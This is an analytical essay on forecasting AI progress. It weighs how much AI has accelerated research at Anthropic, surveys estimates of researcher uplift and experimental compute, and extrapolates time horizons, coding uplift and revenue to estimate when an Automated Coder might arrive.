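The dates also don't match, because the 1.9x is an average over a year and the 80% describes October 2026. In one version of their model, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI was speeding up progress by 1.2x in May. If Anthropic's overall rate was 1.9x all year, AI supplied 0.2 of the extra 0.9 in May and other causes supplied 0.7. By October, with AI's share at 80%, other causes supplied only 0.2. Their contribution would have had to shrink almost exactly as fast as AI's grew, which would be quite a coincidence. It seems more likely that the overall rate rose during the year and was above its average by October. If the October rate was 2x, which is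 METR's rounder estimate, the acceleration attributable to AI was 1.8x.

### Why 1.7x overall needs far more from researchers

An overall acceleration of 1.7x is much bigger than a 1.7x speed-up of researchers' work, because researchers supply only part of what drives progress.

Suppose that training compute grows fivefold a year and software efficiency threefold, so that effective compute grows 15-fold. Progress at 1.7 times this rate means that one year brings as much growth as 1.7 years used to:

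15^1.7 ≈ 100

Effective compute must therefore grow 100-fold a year. Training compute still supplies a factor of five, which leaves a factor of 20 for software. Measured in logarithms, 20-fold growth is 2.7 times as fast as threefold growth:

log 20 / log 3 ≈ 2.7

Software progress must therefore be about 2.7 times as fast as before. If software efficiency was already growing sixfold a year, which is Ho and colleagues' central estimate, software progress needs to be only 2.3 times as fast, because it already accounted for a larger share of total progress.

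Software progress depends on both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which the two matter equally. If experimental compute stays on its old trend, labour has to speed up by the square of the software speed-up, so making software progress 2.7x faster requires a labour speed-up of about 7x. Cotra's own calculation starts from a doubling of overall progress and gives a labour speed-up of 4x to 9x.

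She then raises her estimate to about 10x. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and each later improvement takes more work. Before AI helped much, companies made up for this by hiring more people and buying more compute. If hiring continues at its old rate, the uplift from AI has to keep growing to sustain a faster pace.

Cotra's 10x is a tenfold increase in speed. She compares it to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Ten times as many researchers would achieve much less than researchers working ten times faster, because they would duplicate each other's work and have to wait for each other's results.

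Other estimates of the labour uplift needed to double overall progress vary widely. The lowest comes from Ryan Greenblatt in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He was responding to Anthropic's claim that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the uplift of about 4x that its staff had reported.

| Estimate | Labour uplift needed for 2x overall progress |
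|---|---|
| Greenblatt | about 5x |
| AI Futures Project's model, as Greenblatt understands it | about 8x |
| Cotra | 4–9x at first, about 10x by late 2026 |
| Anthropic | about 40x |

Greenblatt argues that a 40x uplift would much more than double the pace of progress. If it would only double the pace, as Anthropic estimates, AI could hardly explain most of the acceleration that METR measured, because even the highest uplifts that Anthropic's staff have reported are far below 40x.

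### How much faster AI makes researchers

According to The Indian Express, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model in October said it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, they had given half that figure for Claude Mythos 5. Cotra points out that 12x is close to the uplift her calculation requires.

The agreement means little, because the 12x comes from informal Slack polls that staff answered with emoji. METR regards the polls as very weak evidence. People answered with little thought, and one person's uplift is not the same as the company's. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli suspects that the format also inflated the answers, because people who report being 12 times as productive would probably not say they were 1,100% more productive, even though the two are equivalent.

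People have mistaken a slowdown for a speed-up before. In a 2025 METR trial, Joel Becker and colleagues gave 16 experienced developers 246 tasks on software they knew well and decided at random whether AI was allowed for each one. *The effect of AI tools on coding*, a Language Log post, reproduces the abstract, which reports that developers took 19% longer when they could use AI but afterwards believed it had cut their time by 20%. The models in the trial are long out of date, so the 19% can't be applied to researchers at Anthropic now, but people may well still misjudge how much AI speeds them up.

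METR (2026) surveyed people about how much AI raised the value of their work, which is different from how much it sped them up. Respondents estimated a value multiplier of 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

More direct measurements exist, but they are narrow. In a pilot study for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud asked every participant to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model. They randomly assigned each person to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and allowed eight hours of active human work. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x.

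The random assignment removes the problem of self-assessment. It also avoids the bias in workplace comparisons, where people may give AI the tasks that suit it best. However, the result is one model's advantage over another, so the uplift over working without AI should be larger. The result also applies to a single task with an easily measured outcome, unlike much of research.

Counts of output are even harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that this implies a researcher uplift of more than 2x from coding agents alone. In the simplest model he could have in mind, coding has a weight of one third in research output, so eight times as much code gives 8^(1/3) = 2 times the output. Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as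 the old, and others at METR dispute his conclusion. AI often writes longer code than a person would, and companies merge more low-value code when code becomes easier to produce.

OpenAI more usefully asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. Tadepalli, who describes the alternative as going back to GPT-5.2, calculates that these answers imply a labour uplift of only about 1.3x. That would speed up overall progress by 10–12%.

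Tadepalli applies the same test to claims of larger speedups. If AI made Anthropic's researchers seven times as fast, the company should prefer losing 98% of them, or 91% of its experimental compute, to losing frontier AI. The 98% figure comes from treating a sevenfold speedup as equal to 49 times the headcount. He doubts that Anthropic's researchers would accept either trade.

The test is good because it makes people think about a concrete loss. But the 1.3x is an uplift over GPT-5.2, which was already useful, so the uplift over no AI must be higher. The answers also came from a different company. OpenAI's researchers seem to value AI highly. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. But OpenAI does not pay list prices for its own models, and heavy use can produce little.

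Anthropic's R&D Automation Index tracks the share of the company's research that AI carries out at each of several levels of autonomy. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

This is a large change in how Anthropic works, but a share of work does not convert directly into a speed-up. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the rest one task after another, no faster than before, the whole would take 74% as long, a speed-up of 1.35x. But people also work faster with AI help, and METR's interviewees said this help sped up research more than autonomous work did. The 26% therefore leaves out much of AI's effect. It is more useful for tracking change over time, provided the models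 making the ratings apply the same standard each month.

This evidence makes an uplift of 2x or more at Anthropic believable, but it does not establish the 6x or 7x uplift needed for a 1.7x overall acceleration if experimental compute stays on trend.

### The case for experimental compute

That condition may be false. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Tadepalli points out that it did not rule out faster growth in the compute that researchers use for experiments. He uses Greenblatt's model, in which the rate of software progress depends on labour L and experimental compute X:

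rate of software progress ∝ L^0.55 × X^0.45

If experimental compute is twice its trend level, the model predicts that overall progress speeds up by 1.24x, with no change in AI's help.

Tadepalli thinks Anthropic has almost certainly increased its experimental compute. Researchers who can test more ideas get more out of each additional chip, so if Anthropic saw its researchers speed up greatly, it would probably have raised their compute budget above the earlier trend.

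In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli calculates that this brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. The exponents give roughly the same result. If labour and experimental compute rise by the same factor, labour produces 55% of the speed-up in software progress, measured in logarithms, and compute produces 45%. AI's share is then 55% of METR's 80%, or 44%, and the AI-attributable acceleration is 1 + 0.44 × 0.9, or about 1.4x instead of 1.7x.

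The extra compute also reduces the uplift that researchers need. For an overall acceleration of 1.7x, the same model gives these results:

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Required speed-up of software progress | Labour uplift if experimental compute stays on trend | Labour uplift if experimental compute rises equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.7x | 6.2x | 2.7x |
| 6-fold | 2.3x | 4.7x | 2.3x |

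An uplift of 2.3x to 2.7x is much closer to what the better evidence supports. Tadepalli's argument therefore makes METR's measurement of the acceleration easier to believe, even though it implies that AI directly caused less of it.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives compute an even larger role. In its model, experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress, so halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of time horizons, and making researchers faster has no effect. The paper acknowledges that this assumption is contestable. It is hard to test against past data because companies increased their research staff, experiments and training runs together for years.

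One reply to Tadepalli is that METR may already have allowed for experimental compute. It considered whether a shortage would hold back progress over the next year and saw no evidence that it would, so it must have had some information about the supply. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so readers cannot tell what the 80% includes. Another reply is that if Anthropic bought more experimental compute because AI had made its researchers faster, AI is also a cause of that part of the acceleration. Whether to count that part under AI or compute then depends partly on how the categories are defined.

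How long each input can keep growing matters more for a forecast. A company can raise the share of its compute used for experiments only until it runs short for training and customers. If experiments use a quarter of the total, their share can double twice at most. After that, experimental compute can grow only as fast as the company's whole supply. AI's help to researchers has no such limit in sight. A forecaster who gives experimental compute half the credit for the current acceleration should expect part of that acceleration to level off, unless new chips arrive much faster than before.

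Tadepalli also cites Google DeepMind, whose new Gemini models caught up with the leaders in late 2026, although most observers thought its internal models were weaker. He argues that if AI help were decisive, the companies with the best internal models should have pulled further ahead. This is weaker evidence than his argument about compute, because Google has a lot of computing power and its researchers also use AI. Tadepalli also notes that the gap between public models may have closed while a gap between internal models remains.

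Neither side can yet compare a company's acceleration with detailed records of its agents' work, because METR measured the acceleration at Anthropic and the best public data on agents' success come from OpenAI. Naam says he used little or no Anthropic data in his critique of benchmark trends because the company had not released figures of the same quality.

### Anthropic's own account

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what the company must do as its models become more dangerous, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI's automation of research plausibly explains the increase.

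METR (2026) had already said in the spring that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk. According to METR, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with few respondents and coarse questions, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

Anthropic's next risk report, in August, covered the models the company had on 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but said they might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

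The company's estimates rose over the following weeks. Mowshowitz reports that its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.5x or more, and that the later Haiku 5.5 card put it at 1.7x. In early November, Anthropic told prospective shareholders in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that it already had. The policy's wording favours Cotra's conclusion, because the threshold depends only on what Anthropic observes or expects and on whether AI is a plausible explanation. A strict reader could still object that 1.9x is less than 2x and that METR's baseline may not be Anthropic's fastest earlier rate.

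Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, replied to METR on the day it published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his post. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood relative to the policy.

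## Extrapolating a trend to an arrival date

To turn a steady doubling trend into a date, a forecaster needs the current level, the doubling time and the level at which the milestone is reached.

arrival = today + doubling time × log₂(threshold / current level)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings remaining. A quantity that has to grow eightfold needs three doublings, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

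Suppose that the best 80% time horizon was 3.1 hours in May 2026, and that an Automated Coder (AC) needs a horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours. The horizon then has to grow 645-fold, which takes 9.3 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, AC arrives 37 months later, in June 2029, but if each takes 5.5 months, AC arrives 51 months later, in August 2030.

The current horizon affects the arrival date least. Using Naam's 80% horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, instead of 3.1 hours, brings the date forward by only six weeks. The doubling time matters much more because the formula multiplies it by the number of doublings remaining. METR's January table gives doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days, which put a one-year horizon 60, 40 and 27 months away, respectively.

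Forecasters disagree most widely about the threshold. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote in the AI Futures Project's account of its new model that he did not know whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether AC would need 100 years. The formula shows how much this matters:

| Horizon needed for AC | Doublings from 3.1 hours | At 4 months each | At 5.5 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 5.7 | 23 months | 32 months |
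| One year | 9.3 | 37 months | 51 months |
| Three years | 10.9 | 44 months | 60 months |
| 100 years | 16.0 | 64 months | 88 months |

The longest threshold is 1,200 times the shortest, but at the faster rate their arrival dates are less than three and a half years apart. If exponential growth continues, even a very uncertain threshold gives a usable forecast.

The AI Futures Project uses the rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. The slower trend in time horizons goes back to 2019, so by this rule it could run into the 2030s. The fast trend began in 2024 and was a little over two years old in May 2026, so by the same rule it would probably last only until about the autumn of 2028. The June 2029 date depends on the fast trend lasting longer than that.

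### The revision of April 2026

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its dates for AC about a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland had shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought AC would need, from three years to one.

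Putting Kokotajlo's old and new numbers into the formula gives a rough idea of how much each change contributed:

| Doubling time | Threshold | Time from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | Three years | 60 months |
| 4 months | Three years | 44 months |
| 4 months | One year | 37 months |

If the doubling time is changed first, the shorter doubling time brings the date forward by 16 months and the lower threshold by another six. If the threshold is changed first, it accounts for nine months and the doubling time for 14. The threshold therefore produces roughly 30% to 40% of the change, depending on the order.

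These figures illustrate the method but do not reproduce the group's model, which also allows for changing growth in compute, help from AI and doublings that get faster. Lifland's case shows the difference. In the formula, taking one month off the doubling time brings the arrival date forward by 9 to 11 months, but his median moved by about 18 months, even though the April post reports no change in his threshold.

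The faster doubling time also deserves more trust than the lower threshold, because it comes from test results that other people can examine, even if only part of it reflects new models. Kokotajlo lowered the threshold on his own judgement, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, and nobody has measured what horizon an AC needs. A reader who accepts the measurements but not the judgement can keep the three-year threshold and add about six months to the date.

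Opus 4.6 affected Kokotajlo's forecast twice, since its long horizon also supported the faster trend. That is not necessarily double counting, because if a model with a 12-hour horizon is more useful than he expected, he has learned something about how useful a given horizon makes a model, as well as how fast horizons grow. The same reasoning has to apply when models are less useful than expected. Naam's figures for work at OpenAI and Google suggest that models with a given benchmark horizon are less useful than many forecasters assumed, which is a reason to raise the threshold.

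The AI Futures Project also cited evidence from outside the formula. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Some company researchers the group respects still expected automated AI research sooner than the group did. The group gave their opinion a little weight, reasoning that if nobody at the companies thought AC was possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it.

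### Doublings that get faster

So far every doubling has taken the same time. In superexponential growth, each one takes less time than the one before. If the first takes d months and each later one takes r times as long as the last, then n doublings take:

time = d × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

With r = 0.9, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The first takes 4 months and the second 3.6. The 9.3 doublings to a one-year horizon take 25 months instead of 37, and AC arrives in June 2028.

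| Each doubling, compared with the last | Time to a one-year horizon | Time to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 20% shorter | 18 months | 20 months |
| 10% shorter | 25 months | 40 months |
| 5% shorter | 30 months | 80 months |
| The same | 37 months | Never |
| 10% longer | 57 months | Never |

The last column gives the main reason for using such a curve. The AI Futures Project expects AI systems to eventually outperform people on tasks of every length. Such a system's success rate would not drop below 80% at any task length, so its horizon would be infinite. An exponential curve stays finite at every date, so the group concludes that the real curve must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

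On the AI Futures Project's blog, a commenter objected that a superintelligent system is still finite, so its time horizon may grow from 10 years to 10,000 but never becomes infinite. The reply agreed that exponential growth is generally much more common, but argued that time horizons are a special case.

Each doubling of a model's time horizon might be easier than the last. If a model makes serious mistakes at a constant rate and fails when it doesn't catch one, then going from catching 90% of them to 95% doubles its horizon, because half as many get through. The next doubling requires catching 97.5%, an improvement half as large, and a model that catches every mistake can keep working indefinitely. But the mistakes that remain are probably the hardest to notice, and if halving them is equally hard every time, growth stays exponential.

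To estimate an arrival date, a forecaster needs to know whether the doublings get faster between three hours and the threshold, not whether the horizon ever becomes infinite. The group's argument implies that the doublings eventually get faster, but this could happen after a steady exponential has already passed one year in 2029.

The choice has a large effect on the group's own dates. When Kokotajlo made the growth in horizons purely exponential in December 2025 and left his other inputs alone, his AC date moved five years later, to 2034. With a four-month doubling time, it moved back to 2030. Kwa points out in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that this one parameter can move AC from 2028 to 2049. The effect is bigger than in the table partly because growth in compute and staff slows in the full model, which makes the later doublings take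 longer.

Faster doublings also make the threshold less important. With r = 0.9 and a first doubling of four months, lowering the threshold from three years to one brings the arrival date forward by just over two months instead of six. Even a 100-year horizon is 33 months away. A forecaster who uses this curve can worry less about what AC requires but has to be much more confident about r.

### Why past data do not settle the shape

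The two curves take a long time to separate. Suppose two forecasters start from the same horizon and a four-month doubling time, but the second expects each doubling to take 10% less time than the last. Their predicted horizons differ by 3% after six months and by about 30% after a year, which is not much more than the 20% by which METR's correction in March lowered some recent horizons. After two years they differ more than sixfold, but by then the second forecaster expects AC within weeks.

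Even a longer history can fit more than one trend. Doubling times have shortened since 2019, as they would under superexponential growth, but the data also fit a single increase in the growth rate in 2024, when developers began to expand reinforcement learning. In December 2025 Kokotajlo leaned towards the single increase, noting that progress had also sped up on other benchmarks, where nobody had a theoretical reason to expect superexponential growth. He still thought it plausible that the faster progress was the start of superexponential growth.

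The newest results do not show whether the doubling time is steady or shrinking. The doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November 2026 lies between the 4 months that a steady trend predicts and the 3.4 months that shrinking doublings would have reached since May. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review described METR's new results as a continuing exponential, but half a year of results is too little to distinguish the two curves.

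Even a clear upward bend would be hard to interpret. If AI is speeding up AI research, growth in horizons will accelerate over time even when each doubling needs the same increase in effective compute. The AI Futures Project models this effect separately, so its parameter describes how horizons change with effective compute rather than with time. To estimate that parameter from past data, a forecaster would need to know how fast effective compute grew, but published estimates of software progress alone range from no growth to 60-fold a year.

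The human times used to build the scale may also be inconsistent. Kokotajlo believed that METR had used more skilled people for its longer tasks. If so, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, so the scale understates long horizons and could hide an upward bend in the trend. He guessed that the effect was small. He also worried that METR would have to stop measuring by 2027 because long tasks are so expensive to build and time. Kinniment and colleagues have since extended the range of tasks, but the longest horizons, where the curves differ most, remain the hardest to measure.

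### Does any horizon correspond to an Automated Coder?

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had come to doubt that any finite time horizon corresponds to AC. A time horizon measures success on separate tasks, while AC depends on whether a company could do without its engineers, who also decide what to build, notice when a request makes no sense and repair what others have broken. A model could have a very long horizon on self-contained tasks and still be unable to do some of this work.

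The case for a finite threshold is that companies divide large projects into smaller pieces. On METR's fitted curve, the odds of success halve each time task length doubles. If that pattern holds, a model that completes 80% of one-year tasks also completes 99% of two-week tasks. Few human engineers work for more than two weeks without someone reviewing their work. Such a model might well be enough for a company, as long as other AI systems could catch the remaining failures and put the pieces together.

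METR's newest results give some reason to doubt that last condition, because models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. The doubt is smaller for AC than for a Superhuman AI Researcher, because programmers can test most code by running it. A finite threshold therefore seems likely for the coding itself, but its value is very uncertain, and the table's range of one month to 100 years fairly reflects that.

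### Extrapolating coding uplift

The August update therefore introduced a method that the group prefers, which extrapolates coding uplift. The AI Futures Project assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Its simplest version has three parameters, for which Kokotajlo's medians were:

- an uplift of 2x in August 2026
- a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus 1
- an uplift of 20x when AC arrives

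Uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 = 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. AC then arrives in May 2028.

This method depends less on the shape of the curve than extrapolating the time horizon does, because fewer doublings remain. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, AC would arrive after 18 months instead of 21. The same change would make a one-year time horizon arrive a year earlier.

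The method is quite sensitive to today's uplift, on which the evidence varies widely:

| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Doublings to 20x | Time to AC | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 months | April 2030 |
| 1.2x | 6.6 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 1.7x | 4.8 | 24 months | August 2028 |
| 2x | 4.2 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 4x | 2.7 | 13 months | September 2027 |

Kokotajlo treats 1.04x, the bottom of the range in a METR trial, as roughly a lower bound, while 4x is the average that Anthropic's staff reported in April. The formula is most sensitive when uplift is close to 1. A 4% speedup is hard to distinguish from a 20% speedup in a trial, but the difference moves the forecast date for AC by almost a year. At the other extreme, the 12x that Anthropic's staff reported in October's informal polls would leave less than one doubling, or about four months. That figure measures general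 productivity and comes from very weak evidence, so the result is more useful as a warning about the formula's inputs than as a forecast.

The estimate of the doubling time also relies mostly on reports from Anthropic's staff. Their reported uplift rose from 1.25x with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4x with Claude Mythos Preview, about seven months later. Uplift minus 1 therefore grew twelvefold, doubling every two months. Mythos was unusually strong for its release date, so the AI Futures Project treated it as if it had arrived when the long-term trend predicted, which lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months.

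Kokotajlo then lengthened it to 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought uplift was growing more slowly. With 3.5 months, the formula would have given November 2027. His caution seems sensible, because the two surveys are not closely comparable. The first figure is a median for people chosen for being among the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, while the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. The group argues that exaggeration by staff does not affect the growth rate unless it increases over time. This is true if staff exaggerate uplift minus 1 by a constant factor, but not if they exaggerate their total productivity by a constant factor.

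By November, Lifland and colleagues had extrapolated self-reported uplift again, this time for research labour as a whole, and projected a Superhuman AI Researcher in mid-2028. They note two possible errors, which would move the date in opposite directions: an exponential may be too cautious, and staff may be too optimistic about their own productivity.

### Why 20x might not be enough

The 20x threshold comes from a model rather than experience. In the full AI Futures Model, uplift is 32x when AC arrives. The group lowered this for the simple version because the full model doesn't account for using AI on coding tasks that people do more efficiently. Using 32x instead would add three and a half months to the forecast.

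A reader of the August post raised a more serious objection. Uplift measures how much faster people work with AI, so if there are no human coders, there is no output to multiply. The reader wanted evidence that AI could work on its own, and thought it should count for much more than evidence of speed-ups.

Kwa's simpler model makes the objection precise. If AI does a share f of the work almost instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, then:

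speed-up = 1 / (1 − f)

A 20x speed-up means that AI does 95% of the work. If the company dismisses its engineers, nobody does the other 5%, and if that 5% is essential, the rest of the work stops too. Kwa deliberately assumes that AI never automates all of the work, so his model can reach an uplift of 20x or 100x without producing an AC in the strict sense.

The AI Futures Project thinks it unrealistic that some important coding task would always remain for people. In its full model, the automated share follows a curve that levels off at 105%, so it passes 100% at a definite time. Kwa calls the 105% "somewhat arbitrary". The remaining disagreement is about the hardest tasks. If they are only slightly harder than the rest, AC follows soon after a 20x uplift, but if a few need much more capable AI, a company could still need its engineers for years after they become 50 times as fast. The AI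 Futures Project's model has a parameter for this, but nobody can estimate it well while AI does much less than 95% of the work.

Even so, uplift is closer to the milestone than the time horizon, because it measures the work that an AC would take over. A 20x uplift without an AC would still greatly change how AI companies develop software. The time horizon's advantage is that METR can measure it, while most current estimates of uplift rely on what people believe about their own work.

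### Extrapolating revenue

Company accounts are a more objective source than staff surveys. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project did a very simple extrapolation of revenue at leading AI companies, which was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, most of the world's economic output, around the end of 2031. The group called the exercise somewhat silly, because every earlier fast-growing technology industry had eventually levelled off, but still gave it some weight.

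The August version links revenue to capability. The AI Futures Project found that the leading company's annualised revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It extrapolates this relationship to the revenue it guesses a company would have when AC arrives. Because the calculation uses ECI, the forecast date changes if data-centre construction slows or AI speeds up research.

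The index rises by about 15 points a year, so the relationship implies that revenue grows tenfold annually, as Anthropic's had for several years. The group expected this growth to slow soon and used five- to sevenfold a year instead.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #190*, gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or $67 billion at an annual rate. Suppose, for illustration, that AC arrives when the leading company's revenue reaches $1 trillion a year. Revenue then has to grow 15-fold, which takes 20 months at fivefold annual growth and 17 months at sevenfold. If the threshold is $10 trillion, it takes 37 and 31 months respectively at the same growth rates.

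Revenue is a less reliable guide than coding uplift because it can change for reasons unrelated to capability. A company earns more if it moves chips from research to serving customers or raises its prices, and less if competitors undercut it or it keeps its best model for internal use. The group acknowledges that its curve leaves out the share of compute used for customers and the profit margin on it. Even if both stayed constant, revenue might not keep growing tenfold for every 15 points.

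The economist Robin Hanson claims in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, published on Overcoming Bias, that AI companies' revenue has already levelled off, far below what would justify their spending. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's results, at least up to September 2026, because its annualised revenue had only reached the $10 billion range early that year. His argument about demand is stronger. A country that trained its people mainly in mathematics and sold mathematical consulting to the world would not get rich, because the world does not need that much of it. Similarly, an AI that excels at coding and mathematics but little else might earn far less than one that can do most jobs.

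Hanson uses this to argue that AI will have a smaller economic effect than many expect, but it also makes any revenue threshold a less reliable sign of AC. A company could automate all its own coding while its revenue was still modest, especially if it had not yet released the system that did the coding. Another could earn trillions from advertising, office software and customer service while still depending on human engineers. Revenue is a better guide to when AI will do a large share of the economy's work, a milestone closer to TED-AI than to AC.

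## Modelling how compute and software growth feed into the date

A forecaster who extends a straight line through past time horizons, coding uplift or revenue assumes that the causes of the trend will continue. Since 2019 those causes have included rapid growth in computing power, growing research teams and better algorithms. Progress may slow if companies run short of chips, electricity, money or people to hire, and it would speed up if AI did more of the research. To allow for either, the forecaster has to model the inputs separately and estimate how each affects the date.

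### Adding up orders of magnitude

The simplest model of this kind uses effective compute, E = C × S. Suppose that a milestone needs 100,000 times as much effective compute as today's best models, which is five orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Compute that grows fivefold a year adds 0.70 orders a year, and software efficiency that grows threefold adds 0.48. Together they add about 1.18, so the milestone is about 4.3 years away. Changing the growth rates changes the date:

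| Assumption | Time to five orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Both rates continue | 4.3 years |
| Compute growth falls to 2.5-fold a year after two years | 5.0 years |
| Software progresses at twice the pace from the start | 3.0 years |
| Both of these changes happen | 3.3 years |
| Compute growth falls after two years and slows software in proportion | 6.0 years |

Doubling the pace of software progress makes software improve ninefold a year, because each year brings two years of progress at the old rate. In the second row, the compute slowdown delays the date by only nine months because effective compute is already almost halfway to the target when the slowdown begins, and software keeps improving at its old rate. The last row drops the assumption that software keeps that rate, since a shortage of chips for experiments may slow it too.

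*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* goes further and models software progress as depending on compute alone. The paper applies this model to OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. A one-month time horizon at 50% success then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and one at 80% success arrives seven years later than the trend implies. The delay is longer for the harder milestone because more of the progress it requires comes after the slowdown begins.

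To test part of the model, the researchers compared large and small versions of the open models Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the training methods are nearly the same and only the compute differs. Time horizons rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, though they levelled off a little at the highest levels of compute. This supports the link between training compute and time horizons, but it does not test whether software progress depends only on compute, the assumption behind the longest delays.

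Some researchers prefer to extrapolate the trend directly. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's model, one argued that a forecaster who had modelled the chip industry's investment in 1990 would have done worse than one who simply extended Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. In 2013, Nagy and colleagues compared the two approaches on 62 technologies and found that calendar time predicted falling costs almost as well as cumulative production did. But production usually grew exponentially too, so the two methods mostly gave the same predictions. Forecasters can therefore learn little from the comparison about what happens when an input changes pace, which they need to know if compute growth slows after 2028.

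### How the AI Futures Model works

In the table above, the forecaster chooses the rate of software progress. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model instead calculates that rate by modelling a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

The model starts with coding, extrapolating METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder (AC) needs. Below that level, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Human engineers work on the remaining tasks, and extra output on one task makes up only slightly for too little on another. If AI did half the tasks almost instantly and all the engineers moved to the other half, coding output would rise 2.8-fold. The model then takes roughly the square root of that increase, because extra coders speed up a project much less than faster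 coders do, which gives a speed-up of about 1.7x.

Coding labour and compute together determine how many experiments the company can run:

Q = (a × X^(0.65ρ) + (1 − a) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Q is the rate of experiments, X is experimental compute, L is the coding labour from the previous step and a is the weight on compute. ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other, and the group's central estimate for it is about −0.16. If ρ is negative, compute would still limit the rate of experiments at a company with unlimited coders. The group's estimate of how much faster such a company's research could go is mostly a guess, with a 90% range from 2x to about 200x.

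The next step is research taste, T, which measures how much a researcher learns from each experiment. The model sets taste at 1 for the median researcher and 3.7 for one at the 99.9th percentile. AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and AI replaces the weakest researchers first, so average taste rises slowly at first and faster later. Kwa, who summarised the model after talking to its developers, doubts that the scale holds far outside the human range. On this scale, an AI nine standard deviations above the median would choose experiments about 50 times as valuable as the median researcher's, and nobody has evidence for or against that.

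Multiplying taste by the rate of experiments gives research effort, R = T × Q, which determines how fast software improves:

growth rate of S = R / S^β

The equation comes from the economist Charles Jones's model of innovation. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as S rises.

Finally, the model multiplies S by training compute to get the new effective compute. The forecaster sets the path of training compute in advance. Higher effective compute lets AI automate more coding and improves its taste, and the calculation starts again. With Lifland's parameters the median date for AC was late 2030, and with Kokotajlo's it was 2029. The group says only some of the parameter values are based on data and the others are intuitive guesses.

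### The condition for runaway growth

Even after AI has automated all research, the loop may not keep accelerating. Suppose that compute and coding stay fixed, so that only research taste improves. If each doubling of effective compute brings m doublings of taste, T grows in proportion to S^m, and the equation for software becomes:

growth rate of S ∝ S^(m − β)

If m is greater than β, each doubling takes less time than the last until software approaches its physical limits. If m is smaller than β, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI's ability to find them, and growth fades unless compute increases.

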